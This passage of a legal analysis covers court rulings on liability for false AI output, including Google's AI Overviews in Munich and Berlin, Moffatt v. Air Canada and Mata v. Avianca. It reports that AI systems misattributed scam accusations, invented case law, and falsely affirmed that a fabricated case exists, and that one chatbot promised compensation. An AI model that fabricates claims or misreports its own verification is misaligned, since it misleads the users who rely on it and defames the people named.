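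## The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews, and the Berlin ruling that went the other way

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich barred Google from repeating a list of accusations about two German publishers that had appeared in its AI Overviews. The publishers obtained the order less than four months after their first complaint, without having to prove that anyone at Google was at fault, whereas Starbuck still has to prove what people there knew. Four days later, in a dispute about perfume, a regional court in Berlin treated AI Overviews as a new format for search results.

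### Two publishers and another company's scam

The claimants in Munich were a publishing house with 12 brands, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. German lawyers cite the judgment as LG München I (2026), where LG stands for Landgericht, a regional court. It concerns two searches in January 2026 that combined the shop's name with "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". Google's autocomplete suggested that word when a user entered the name.

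On 20 January the overview opened with "Yes" and stated that the company was known for dubious business practices. Six days later a second overview also answered yes and referred to signs of scams. Together, the overviews linked the publishers to other firms with bad reputations. They also stated that the publishers lured customers into subscriptions, billed for services after telephone calls that never took place, withheld digital content that customers had paid for, and changed names to avoid being traced.

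The first source listed in both overviews was an article in which a law firm warned about a different company. The article did not mention the publishers, and no linked page connected them with that company. Google's system had apparently attached a report to the wrong name, as it seems to have done with MacIsaac.

The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they completed. On 10 February the search still returned much the same accusations. Google asked for more information on 24 February. Later overviews told users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm, so the system could produce the right answer.

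### Direct and indirect responsibility

German courts let people and companies demand an end to unlawful interference with their reputation, under section 1004 of the Civil Code read together with general tort law. The claim is made against the "Störer", which Vetrugno translates as "interferer" in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. Fault is irrelevant because the claim is meant to stop the interference, not to punish anyone or compensate for past harm.

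A direct interferer causes the harm by its own conduct, as a newspaper does when it prints a false accusation. An indirect interferer knowingly contributes to harm that somebody else causes, and could lawfully have prevented it. A company that hosts a forum is usually an indirect interferer when a user posts a false accusation, and generally has to act only after a warning.

German courts have normally treated search engines as indirect interferers. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, reasoned that nobody could find their way around the internet without search engines, and that a duty to vet every page in advance would threaten their existence. A search company also has no contact with the people who wrote those pages and can't easily investigate the content. It therefore has to act only when a specific notice reveals a violation that is obvious at first glance.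 In 2013 the same court had held Google responsible in principle for its autocomplete suggestions, but required it to check them only once it knew of a possible violation.

A search company loses this lighter treatment if it adopts other people's content as its own. It does so if a reasonable average user would conclude from the whole presentation that the company had taken responsibility for the content. Courts are supposed to be cautious about finding this.

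Google relied on both decisions. It argued that the complaints had not revealed an obvious violation, because it could not know whether the publishers were connected with the other firms. That would have been a serious defence under the rule for search engines, so the outcome depended largely on whose statement the overview was.

### Why the court attributed the text to Google

The Munich judges began with the overview's wording. A results page shows links and short extracts, but the overview answered the user's question, set out the supposed features of the scam under a separate heading, and ended with advice on what to do. None of the cited pages had that structure. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) objects that search engines have always ranked and arranged information automatically, and doubts that putting the result into sentences should make Google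 its author. That objection would have had considerable force if the overview had been a faithful summary.

The overview was not faithful to the pages it linked, and the judges gave this more weight than its style. None of those pages contained the connection with the other firms or the claim about frequent name changes between them. Both were hallucinations in the strict sense, and the court could not attribute them to any outside author.

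The court also relied on Google's control over the system. Google had introduced it and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The judges described Google as a "provider" under the EU's AI Act but held that the Act itself gave the publishers no claim.

In an earlier copyright case, LG München I (2025), another chamber of the same court held that the operators of a language model are responsible for infringing output because they control it. A user may take over that control by provoking the output, but not by entering a simple prompt. This distinction is relevant because a company might argue that the user also controls the output by choosing the question. Copyright has its own rules, but the distinction fits the publishers' case well, since the user had typed a shop's name and added a word that Google suggested.

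Google could also have checked the overview without investigating anybody, by comparing the text with the source pages, both of which it had. The comparison would have shown that the law firm's article was about someone else. According to the court, Google had not made it even after the complaints. This part of the reasoning applies best to mix-ups and inventions, because a comparison with the sources wouldn't catch a falsehood that the system had copied accurately from one of them.

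The judges then addressed the 2018 decision's concern for the survival of search engines. They reasoned that links already make the internet usable, so people can manage without overviews, even if overviews are convenient. Google had claimed at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but had offered nothing to support this.

Finally, the court considered what would happen if it applied the ordinary search-engine rule. The publishers could not sue the law firm, which had written nothing about them, and Google could decline to act on any claim that was not obviously false. The victim of an invented accusation would then have nobody to sue until the falsehood became obvious to Google. This argument is strong for invented claims but weaker when a web page contains the same accusation, because the victim can sue the page's author.

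The judgment nevertheless covers some claims that may have had a basis online. Google submitted negative reviews and forum posts about the publishers, some of them complaining about unjustified payment demands and changes of name. The court held that Google had adopted any such complaints as its own by rewording them. Because the accusations were damaging, Google had to show that they were probably true, and reviews by unknown customers were not enough. Under this ruling, Google can therefore be liable for overviews that present real anonymous complaints as fact, as well as for hallucinations.

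The court classed the sentence about dubious business practices as an opinion, and German constitutional law protects even unreasonable opinions. But this opinion rested mainly on the supposed connection with the other firms, which an affidavit contradicted. The judges added that an algorithm's output does not express anyone's conviction. They regarded the overview primarily as part of Google's business, so they gave the company's freedom of expression little weight.

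### Links that the user could have opened

Google's lawyers argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can check an overview by opening the links. The court accepted that users could check the links but held that this did not excuse Google. It drew on older cases about people who read only the front page of a newspaper. Under those cases, a publisher is responsible for a headline that makes a complete and false statement, even if the article inside corrects it.

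An overview is also self-contained. Nothing in this one indicated that it might be unreliable, though a small menu beside it led to further explanations. The judges pointed out that the feature would be much less useful if people had to open every link before believing the answer.

Some evidence suggests that many people don't open the linked sources. PPC Land cites research on 300,000 search terms in which clicks on the highest-ranking pages fell by 34.5 per cent when an overview appeared. This is consistent with the court's assumption that readers often stop at the summary, but it does not measure how often users verify a claim, since someone might open a lower-ranking source.

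In Walters's case, the Georgia court relied heavily on OpenAI's warnings, which the one known reader had seen. The Munich court considered an ordinary user who saw no comparable warning, so it did not have to decide whether a prominent warning would have protected Google. The Munich court's comparison with headlines suggests that a general reminder to check would not be enough.

### The EU's protection for intermediaries

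The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 limits the liability of companies that transmit, temporarily store or host other people's information. Under Article 6, a hosting company is not liable for illegal material supplied by a user unless it knows about the material and fails to act quickly. *KI Flash* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm SKW Schwarz, explains that search engines and platforms usually have this kind of protection until they learn of a violation and fail to respond.

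The European rule is less generous than Section 230 in the United States, which protects companies even after a complaint. But both apply only to information that came from somebody else. The Munich court found that the overview was Google's own statement, so it held that Google was not acting merely as a host and could not rely on Article 6.

The court noted that the publishers might have obtained an injunction even if Article 6 had applied, because the article still allows national courts to order a protected company to end or prevent a violation. Losing the protection could matter more to Google in a later claim for compensation.

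### What the order does, and what it leaves open

Each breach of the injunction could cost Google up to €250,000. Google argued that the order was unnecessary because machine learning had since revised the text and the accusations no longer appeared. The court replied that they might reappear. Under German law, a company can usually remove that risk by formally promising to pay a penalty if it repeats the violation, but Google had made no such promise. The judges declined to limit the order to Germany.

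The publishers lost on two points. One overview had stated that they worked with a debt-collection agency. The court did not consider this statement damaging enough to put the burden of proof on Google, and the publishers' affidavit did not address the matter, so that claim failed. The publishers also wanted to ban the statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. Neither overview contained that statement, and the court would not prohibit a conclusion that readers might have drawn for themselves.

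This was an interim ruling, based on affidavits and documents without a full trial, and it awarded no damages. German tort law generally requires intent or negligence for damages of this kind, so the finding of direct interference does not establish that Google would have to pay for lost sales. If someone claimed those losses, a court would again have to consider what precautions Google should have taken.

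The judgment is also less strict about notice than the term "direct interferer" suggests. The January overviews appeared before anyone had complained, and the court found it conceivable that Google's duty to check a particular statement begins only with a complaint. It did not decide the point because the publishers had complained both by email and through the form. But it refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. Grünecker suggests that this refusal may eventually matter more to search companies than the question of authorship, and that seems right. A company that receives a specific complaint can no longer argue that the falsehood was not obvious if a comparison with its own sources would have exposed it. The ruling is much less helpful to a business that loses customers before it discovers the overview.

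*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported on 15 June that Google was set to appeal. Google told journalists that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way overviews display web content, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*. No decision on an appeal appears to have become public by early December 2026. The appeal would go to the Higher Regional Court in Munich and no further, because German procedure bars interim injunction cases from the Federal Court of Justice.

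### Perfume copies in Berlin

The claimant in Berlin belonged to a perfume and cosmetics group and was authorised to enforce the trade marks of several well-known perfumes. It objected to what Google showed users who asked for "Duftzwillinge" ("scent twins"), which are cheaper perfumes that imitate famous ones. AI Overviews and AI Mode, a feature that answers questions in a continuing conversation, named suppliers of imitations and linked to their shops. For some searches, Google also displayed advertisements for imitations above the overview.

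The company claimed trade mark infringement and unfair competition, and LG Berlin II (2026) rejected both claims. Infringement under EU trade mark law requires that the defendant itself used the mark, meaning that it controlled the use and made it part of its own commercial communication. The European Court of Justice had held in 2010 that Google does not use a trade mark merely by letting advertisers buy it as a search keyword.

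The Berlin judges extended that approach to AI. They held that users recognise an overview as a summary of search results and do not expect Google to write content of its own. The links and preview images make this clear, but the court thought users would understand it even if the text did not expressly mention its sources. It also found that Google did not steer the content, which depended on what other people had published. Nothing indicated that the system favoured Google's advertisers.

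The unfair competition claim failed because Google and the perfume company were not competitors. Google did not sell perfume, was not paid for the links in the text, and at most increased the imitators' sales as a side effect.

### Where the two courts disagree

The Berlin judgment is narrower than The Decoder's report that the court limited Google to the liability of an indirect contributor. The perfume company had expressly said its case was not about whether Google had failed to act after learning of someone else's violation, so the judges had no reason to define Google's duties after a complaint. The case also did not depend on an invented fact, since imitation perfumes exist and their sellers do compare them with famous brands.

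The two results are therefore compatible. The Berlin court's reasoning would not easily have helped Google avoid liability in Munich, because the worst accusations there did not come from information other people had published. Even if the Berlin court had treated the overviews as Google's own text, the perfume company would still have had to show that Google was using the trade marks to promote its own business.

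The courts disagree about how much control Google has over the content of AI Overviews. The Munich court held Google responsible for the content because Google alone controlled the algorithms, while the Berlin court found that Google had no decisive influence on it. The Berlin finding makes sense if it means only that Google was not promoting particular perfumes. It is unconvincing as a general description, because Google's software selects the pages, weights them and writes the summary.

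The two courts' views of the user are easier to reconcile. People can know that an overview summarises other websites and still expect the summary to be accurate. The websites would then be responsible for what they published, and Google for anything its system added or attached to the wrong person.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an overview accurately repeats a false accusation from a website. The Munich court's treatment of the customer reviews suggests that Google would be a direct interferer once its system had rephrased the accusation. The Berlin court's description suggests that Google would only have displayed a search result. To avoid both extremes, a court could require Google to check the claim after a complaint and visibly attribute it to its source in the meantime.

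### Other German rulings

German courts had begun to deal with false AI statements in 2025, under several different laws.

| Court and date | System | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 10 September 2025 | AI Overviews | Competition law | Claim failed, as the overview was not false |
| Hamburg, 23 September 2025 | Grok | Personality rights | Court held the chatbot's operator responsible |
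| Hamm, 12 May 2026 | A company's website chatbot | Unfair competition | Court held the company responsible |
| Munich, 28 May 2026 | AI Overviews | A company's personality rights | Court banned most of the accusations |
| Berlin, 1 June 2026 | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Trade marks and unfair competition | Claim failed |
| Aachen, 24 September 2026 | AI Mode | Personality rights | Court banned the false statements |

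The Frankfurt case concerned a medical AI Overview. The court accepted that a false overview could unlawfully obstruct a competitor, which would let businesses use antitrust law against AI errors, as heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* explains. The Berlin claimant might have considered that route, but it requires a false statement. The Hamburg court applied personality rights to something Grok had made up, reaching the central point of the Munich ruling eight months before the Munich court did, though for a chatbot rather than a search engine.

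The Aachen case is the closest successor to the Munich case. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a doctor who left his post as head of department and professor at a university hospital in June 2026. On 28 August, a colleague told him about a Google search for his name and the German word for suspension from work. AI Mode had attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former professor.

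The doctor wrote to Google the same day to explain the mistake, and Google answered that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September also achieved nothing. The court issued its order on 24 September, relying expressly on the Munich judgment. Because it also relied on the two warnings, it did not settle whether Google is responsible before anyone complains.

According to the Aachen judges, Google could have discovered the error by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. That places too much trust in the AI, because a chatbot may agree with an objection simply because someone raised it. It would have been better to compare the answer with the underlying reports and see which professor they named.

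The Hamm case involved a smaller company that offered aesthetic treatments and whose website chatbot answered questions and booked appointments. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot whether the company's two directors, Rick and Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said they were, although the website had never described them as specialists, according to a court text published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW. The Higher Regional Court in Hamm held the company responsible under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. Vetrugno expects that appeal to give the court its chance to consider who is responsible for an AI system's statements, though the defendant would be a company that used a chatbot to serve its customers rather than Google.

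## Moffatt v. Air Canada: a company bound by what its chatbot told a customer

More than two years before the Hamm judgment, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay for its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt had an easier case than Walters or Starbuck because he was a customer who read the false statement, believed it and spent money as a result.

### A discount claimed after the flight

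Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced prices for people travelling because a close relative has died. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, using a refund form. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to another Air Canada page, which said the policy did not cover requests made after travel was complete.

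Moffatt also telephoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. Nothing in evidence suggests they discussed when to apply for it. Moffatt then bought two one-way tickets at full price, for $794.98 and $845.38 in Canadian dollars, and applied for the discount on 17 November, the day before flying home. Even under the policy on the linked page, Moffatt might therefore have qualified for a discount on the return ticket, but the decision does not discuss this.

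After weeks of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An employee admitted that the reply contained "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund.

### What Moffatt had to prove

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal claim. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case from documents, without a hearing, and treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, the usual Canadian name for negligent misstatement. The claim has five elements: a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss.

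Rivers based the duty on the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer. The bank in Hedley Byrne had avoided such a duty with a disclaimer. Air Canada tried to rely on its tariff, which contains its conditions of carriage, but Rivers rejected that defence as unproven because the airline did not give the tribunal the relevant part. A company that gives the tribunal a clear and prominent term might do better.

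The falsehood was easy to establish because the chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's own policy.

Rivers' finding of carelessness has much less support. He held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but he had no evidence of who had written the reply or how anyone had tested it. In effect, he inferred carelessness from an unexplained error on the company's own website. That was fair because the company had the evidence and offered none. But other companies can't learn from the decision how much testing would have been enough.

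The airline provided no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have been an older kind that selects from replies written by staff. If so, the false answer was a person's mistake, not a hallucination. Rivers thought it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a static page. That is convincing on who is responsible, but the technology affects what reasonable care requires. An employee can check a fixed reply against the fare policy in minutes. A language model may answer differently each time, so the company has to test many versions of the question and decide how many errors it can accept.

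### The link, and the chatbot as a separate party

On reliance, Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. A Munich court later gave a similar answer when Google pointed to the links beside an AI Overview.

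The chatbot's reply was complete, with a deadline and a form to fill in, and gave Moffatt no reason to look further. Riehl, by contrast, could see several contradictions when he read ChatGPT's accusation against Walters. A stricter tribunal might still have held Moffatt partly at fault, since the reply included the link.

Air Canada's best-known argument is partly Rivers' paraphrase. The airline said it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own ...", and called it "a remarkable submission". The argument would have been weak even for a human employee, because companies are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work. Treating the chatbot as a separate party would also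 have left Moffatt with nobody to sue.

### The award and its weight as precedent

Rivers compared the price of the tickets with what they would have cost at the $380 fare plus taxes and charges. Air Canada had not supplied a different fare, so he inferred that it had no evidence of one. The price difference is a sensible measure of the loss, because a correct answer would have let Moffatt request the discount before flying.

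He awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02. The damages appear to be $20 too low because of two slips, and would otherwise have been $670.88. The two tickets cost $1,640.36 together, but the decision uses $1,630.36. It also gives the reduced cost of the outward flight as $474.23, when the listed amounts add up to $464.23.

The decision does not bind any court. In a message to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that had analysed the problem "only rather superficially". *Proving AI's misrepresentation*, in the Canadian Bar Association's *National Magazine*, said the rules on AI and corporate liability probably won't come from a small claims court.

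### Later rulings on chatbots

The Hamm court heard a fuller defence. Aesthetify, the company whose chatbot called its directors specialists, argued that the system worked autonomously and that nobody could tell what had caused the answers. It also said an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's own texts, none of which contained the error. According to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the chatbot gave the directors three different specialist titles when asked three versions of the question. Two of those titles do not exist in Germany. Each time, the chatbot also described the directors' expertise or offered an appointment.

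The judges compared the chatbot with software that assembles contracts from a customer's answers. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had held in 2021 that a company acts through such software even though no employee decides on each document. The judges also relied on Aesthetify's response to the consumer organisation's warning. The company switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction to answer questions about specialists neutrally and a filter that suppressed the German word for specialist. For the court, the success of these changes proved that the company had enough control for the answers to count as its own conduct. Because some of the company's other doctors had been specialists, the filter might also make the chatbot withhold a true answer about them.

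DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that *Moffatt* and Hamm may be part of a trend towards holding companies, in effect, strictly liable for chatbots on their own websites. The law firm had found no similar American decision by June 2026. But a 2025 California law, AB 316, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was partly at fault.

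Customers do not always win. A customer of the online bank Bunq wanted to stop a dubious company from taking money from her current account. Bunq's chatbot suggested several options, including moving the money to her savings account, which allowed only two withdrawals a month. She moved it, repeatedly hit the limit, and could not freely use her savings from mid-May to August 2025. Kifid (2026), the Dutch financial complaints body, rejected her claim for €8,159.66 because the chat log showed that the chatbot had told her she had two withdrawals left that month.

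That was a weak warning for someone who did not know the limit existed. Kifid accepted that she might not have realised it at the time, but held that she bore that risk. The log was decisive for the bank, as the screenshot had been for Moffatt.

A Chinese case involved a general-purpose chatbot. Sixth Tone reports that in June 2025 a user named Liang asked it about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he presented proof, the chatbot promised compensation if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* says he claimed 9,999 yuan, although the chatbot had promised 100,000.

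The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* explains that the promise did not express the provider's intention, and that the AI could not act as its agent. The provider was liable only if it was at fault. According to the lawyers Song and Wang, the provider had met its duty of care by using common methods of improving accuracy and warning users that answers might be wrong.

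Air Canada knew its own refund policy and used its chatbot to explain it to customers, while the Chinese provider could not reasonably check every fact about every university. A company therefore has a much weaker excuse for errors about its own prices, policies or staff than for errors about the wider world. The Hangzhou court's treatment of the promise is harder to apply to a customer chatbot, because an airline that lets software quote refund terms invites customers to treat those terms as the airline's own.

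### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

The most detailed English guidance on these questions comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice supports. Its chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. On 7 July 2026 the taskforce published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a 130-page legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues on harm that nobody caused deliberately. The statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The new statement is likely to influence judges because they have few decisions on AI to follow.

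The taskforce concludes that existing law can deal with AI without a special statute. To claim over a false answer, a claimant must first show that a legal person made the statement, had it made on their behalf, or adopted it. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that no English court has decided whether an AI system can make a statement on a person's behalf. But a court would probably attribute the answers of a chatbot on a business's website to that business, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. On that point, the result would be the same as in *Moffatt*.

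The statement sets a higher bar for carelessness than Rivers did. It requires a careless decision in designing, testing or deploying the chatbot that allowed the false answer. A wrong answer alone does not identify such a decision, so a customer with only a screenshot could struggle to do so. England's Misrepresentation Act 1967 may offer an easier route to someone who made a contract because of the other side's false statement. The business must then prove that it believed what it said and had reasonable grounds to do so, which is difficult if no employee saw the answer before the customer did.

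Labels and warnings could matter more in England than they did in British Columbia. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that a provider is less likely to count as the maker of a statement if it clearly labels the output as AI-generated and unreviewed, though it may still imply something about how well it developed and tested the tool. The taskforce's reasoning fits a business that merely passes on output it knows nothing about, but it would be a weak defence for an airline whose chatbot misstates the airline's own refund policy.

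Moffatt could easily show that the chatbot's answer led to the loss, but a claimant under the taskforce's approach might also have to show that better design or testing would have prevented the answer. Experts could test this by rerunning the system with different inputs or safeguards. If the company failed to keep the necessary records, a court could draw inferences in the claimant's favour.

The statement also mentions Fairchild (2002), in which the House of Lords relaxed the usual test because science could not establish which employer's asbestos had caused a worker's cancer. A claimant had only to show that an employer had materially increased the risk. English courts have not extended this approach beyond personal injury, so a customer who lost a discount could not rely on it.

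Nobody is vicariously liable for an AI system as an employer is for an employee, because the system is not a person. But a developer or deployer may be liable in negligence for harm the system causes when acting autonomously, unless that kind of harm was unforeseeable. The outcome depends on what the system can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely people supervised it or should have. A false statement about refunds is plainly foreseeable. The answer is less clear for agents that divide a task among themselves and act with little human input, and the taskforce accepts that courts may have to develop the law for them.

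### Who pays once the customer has been compensated

A customer normally has no reason to care who built the chatbot, but the company that compensates the customer does, because the fault may lie with the model or with the firm that adapted it. The taskforce expects contracts to decide most disputes over who was at fault.

Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*, explain that a deployer may also seek a contribution from the tool's developer unless their contract prevents or limits it. The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 allows this only if the developer is also liable to the customer for the same damage. That is a serious obstacle if the developer supplied only a general-purpose model. The taskforce thinks such a developer is unlikely to be making a statement to the chatbot's users, or to owe them a duty of care over uses it could not foresee. A firm that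 builds a chatbot to explain an airline's fares is more likely to be liable, since it knows who will rely on the answers and what they will ask.

A developer's standard terms can leave the deployer with most of the loss. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023, for example, generally capped each side's liability at the amount the business customer had paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI promised to cover the customer's losses from claims that its services infringed intellectual property, while the customer promised to cover OpenAI's losses from claims over applications the customer had built with those services. OpenAI's promise would not cover a passenger's complaint about a false refund policy, but the customer's might well.

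Suppose an airline pays a developer $20,000 a year and its chatbot gives 100 passengers the answer that Moffatt received (both figures are invented). At $650.88 each, the airline owes them $65,088. Even if the developer has broken the contract, a cap of one year's fees leaves the airline to pay at least $45,088. If the developer never promised accurate answers, the airline may recover nothing. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit in a supplier's standard terms, but a large company that accepted the limit with legal advice may find it hard to argue that the limit is unreasonable.

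A&O Shearman describes businesses in this position as the "squeezed middle". They may be unable to exclude liability to customers or pass the loss on to the developer, and may need insurance to cover it. Aesthetify's contract with the outside firm would show whether that firm shared the cost of the Hamm case, but it did not affect Aesthetify's liability to the consumer organisation.

The taskforce also suggests that a firm which issues updates to fix known risks is more likely to have assumed a duty of care. Like the Hamm court's use of Aesthetify's repairs, this could seem to penalise a company for correcting its chatbot. A&O Shearman expects companies to have little incentive to do nothing, because leaving a known fault in place makes both harm and a finding of negligence more likely. Deployers can reduce the uncertainty by requiring developers to announce model changes, repair specific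 errors by a deadline, and keep test results and logs. Without those records, a deployer may compensate its customers and then be unable to prove that the developer was at fault.

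## Lawyers and consultants who passed on invented sources

A company that compensates customers for a chatbot's mistake can try to recover the money from the developer. Lawyers who file material that a chatbot invented in court are in a weaker position, because they have vouched for it themselves.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. According to Judge Kevin Castel in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the research service at Schwartz's firm gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine".

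Schwartz first told ChatGPT to "argue" his point, then asked for cases that supported it, and later for more. ChatGPT produced excerpts from decisions that did not exist. Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for style but had not opened any of the cases.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. In April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and the plaintiff's lawyers submitted more text from ChatGPT. One supposed appeals court ruling, *Varghese*, began as a claim over a man's death and turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight.

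Schwartz asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial databases. Nothing suggests that it had searched either one. Schwartz had already looked for the full decision and failed to find it. He first told the court that ChatGPT had assured him its content was reliable, and later that its answer had confirmed his suspicions.

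Castel wrote that there was "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool. He punished the lawyers under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, which requires anyone who presents a filing to certify that they have reasonably inquired into the law behind it. Because he had raised the matter on his own initiative, he had to find bad faith and not just carelessness. He found that Schwartz had acted in bad faith by staying silent about his failed search, and LoDuca by signing two documents without checking anything. LoDuca had also falsely told the court that he was on holiday. Castel said the record would have looked "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the problem in March or April.

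The two lawyers and their firm had to jointly pay the court $5,000. They also had to write to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. Avianca had not asked for its legal costs, so it received nothing for the time its lawyers spent looking for the cases.

### More than 2,300 decisions

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some decisions where a party's use of AI was alleged but unconfirmed. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most are American, partly because American court records are easier to search. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026)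 reached a hundred suspected or confirmed British cases in October.

The number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The last figure covers just over half the quarter, and the others may still rise as he finds more decisions. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Better tools may also leave errors that are harder to notice, such as a real case cited for something it does not say.

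Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries on 12 October 2026. Of 1,492 entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. For most of the lawyers' entries, nobody recorded which AI tool was used.

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), an earlier analysis of 114 American cases, found that 90 per cent of the law firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were solo practices. Small practices make up much of the profession, so this doesn't prove that their lawyers are more careless. Like Schwartz, they may have less money for research services and fewer colleagues to check a draft.

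Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, "all things considered". But his database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented material, since nobody knows how many such filings there are or how many errors went unnoticed.

### What lawyers pay

Vaquill found a recorded professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. It found a sum of money in 158 entries, including some of the same ones, with a median of $3,000. These sums include both penalties and awards of the other side's legal fees.

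In one of the milder responses, a federal appeals court in Chicago only reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", although a dissenting judge wanted sanctions, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a judge in another case fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

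Several courts have given more weight to what lawyers did after someone found the error than to the error itself. The table relies mainly on Vaquill's summaries. For *LeTennier*, a New York appeal with 23 fake citations, it relies on NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*.

| Decision | Conduct that counted against the lawyer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Crabill (Colorado, 2023) | Falsely blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
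| Couvrette (Oregon, 2025 and 2026) | Deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they had supported | $110,204 |
| LeTennier (New York) | Cited more fake cases after learning of the problem | $5,000 for the AI-related misconduct |
| Fletcher (Fifth Circuit, 2026) | Was not forthcoming about the errors | $2,500 |
| Lnu (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | Corrected the errors without disclosing the use of AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension |

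In *Lnu v. Blanche*, a federal appeals court for the western states sanctioned two lawyers on 3 June 2026. They had filed a motion to correct their errors, which was more than Schwartz and LoDuca did in their first two months, but they did not disclose in it that they had used AI, or apologise. The court fined each of them $2,500, barred them from practising before it for six months and imposed a two-year certification requirement on their firm. It wrote that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" if the motion had included a disclosure and an apology.

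According to the court, lawyers who discover an error must immediately tell the judges and the other side, and explain where the error came from. A judge who knows that a chatbot produced a wrong citation has reason to check every other citation in the brief, when they might otherwise assume it was a typing mistake. The suspension is a much heavier punishment than the fine because it stops the lawyers from earning fees in that court for half a year.

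Feldman's *After the Hallucination* (2026) found a similar pattern in 100 recent cases. Courts based the penalty on the seriousness of the error and often increased it for delay, concealment or blaming others. This encourages lawyers to admit their errors, but it also makes the reported sanctions a poor guide to how severely courts punish the original failure to check.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

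When a consultant passes on invented sources, the client usually has to rely on the contract. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found many errors in the final report, dated 4 July 2025.

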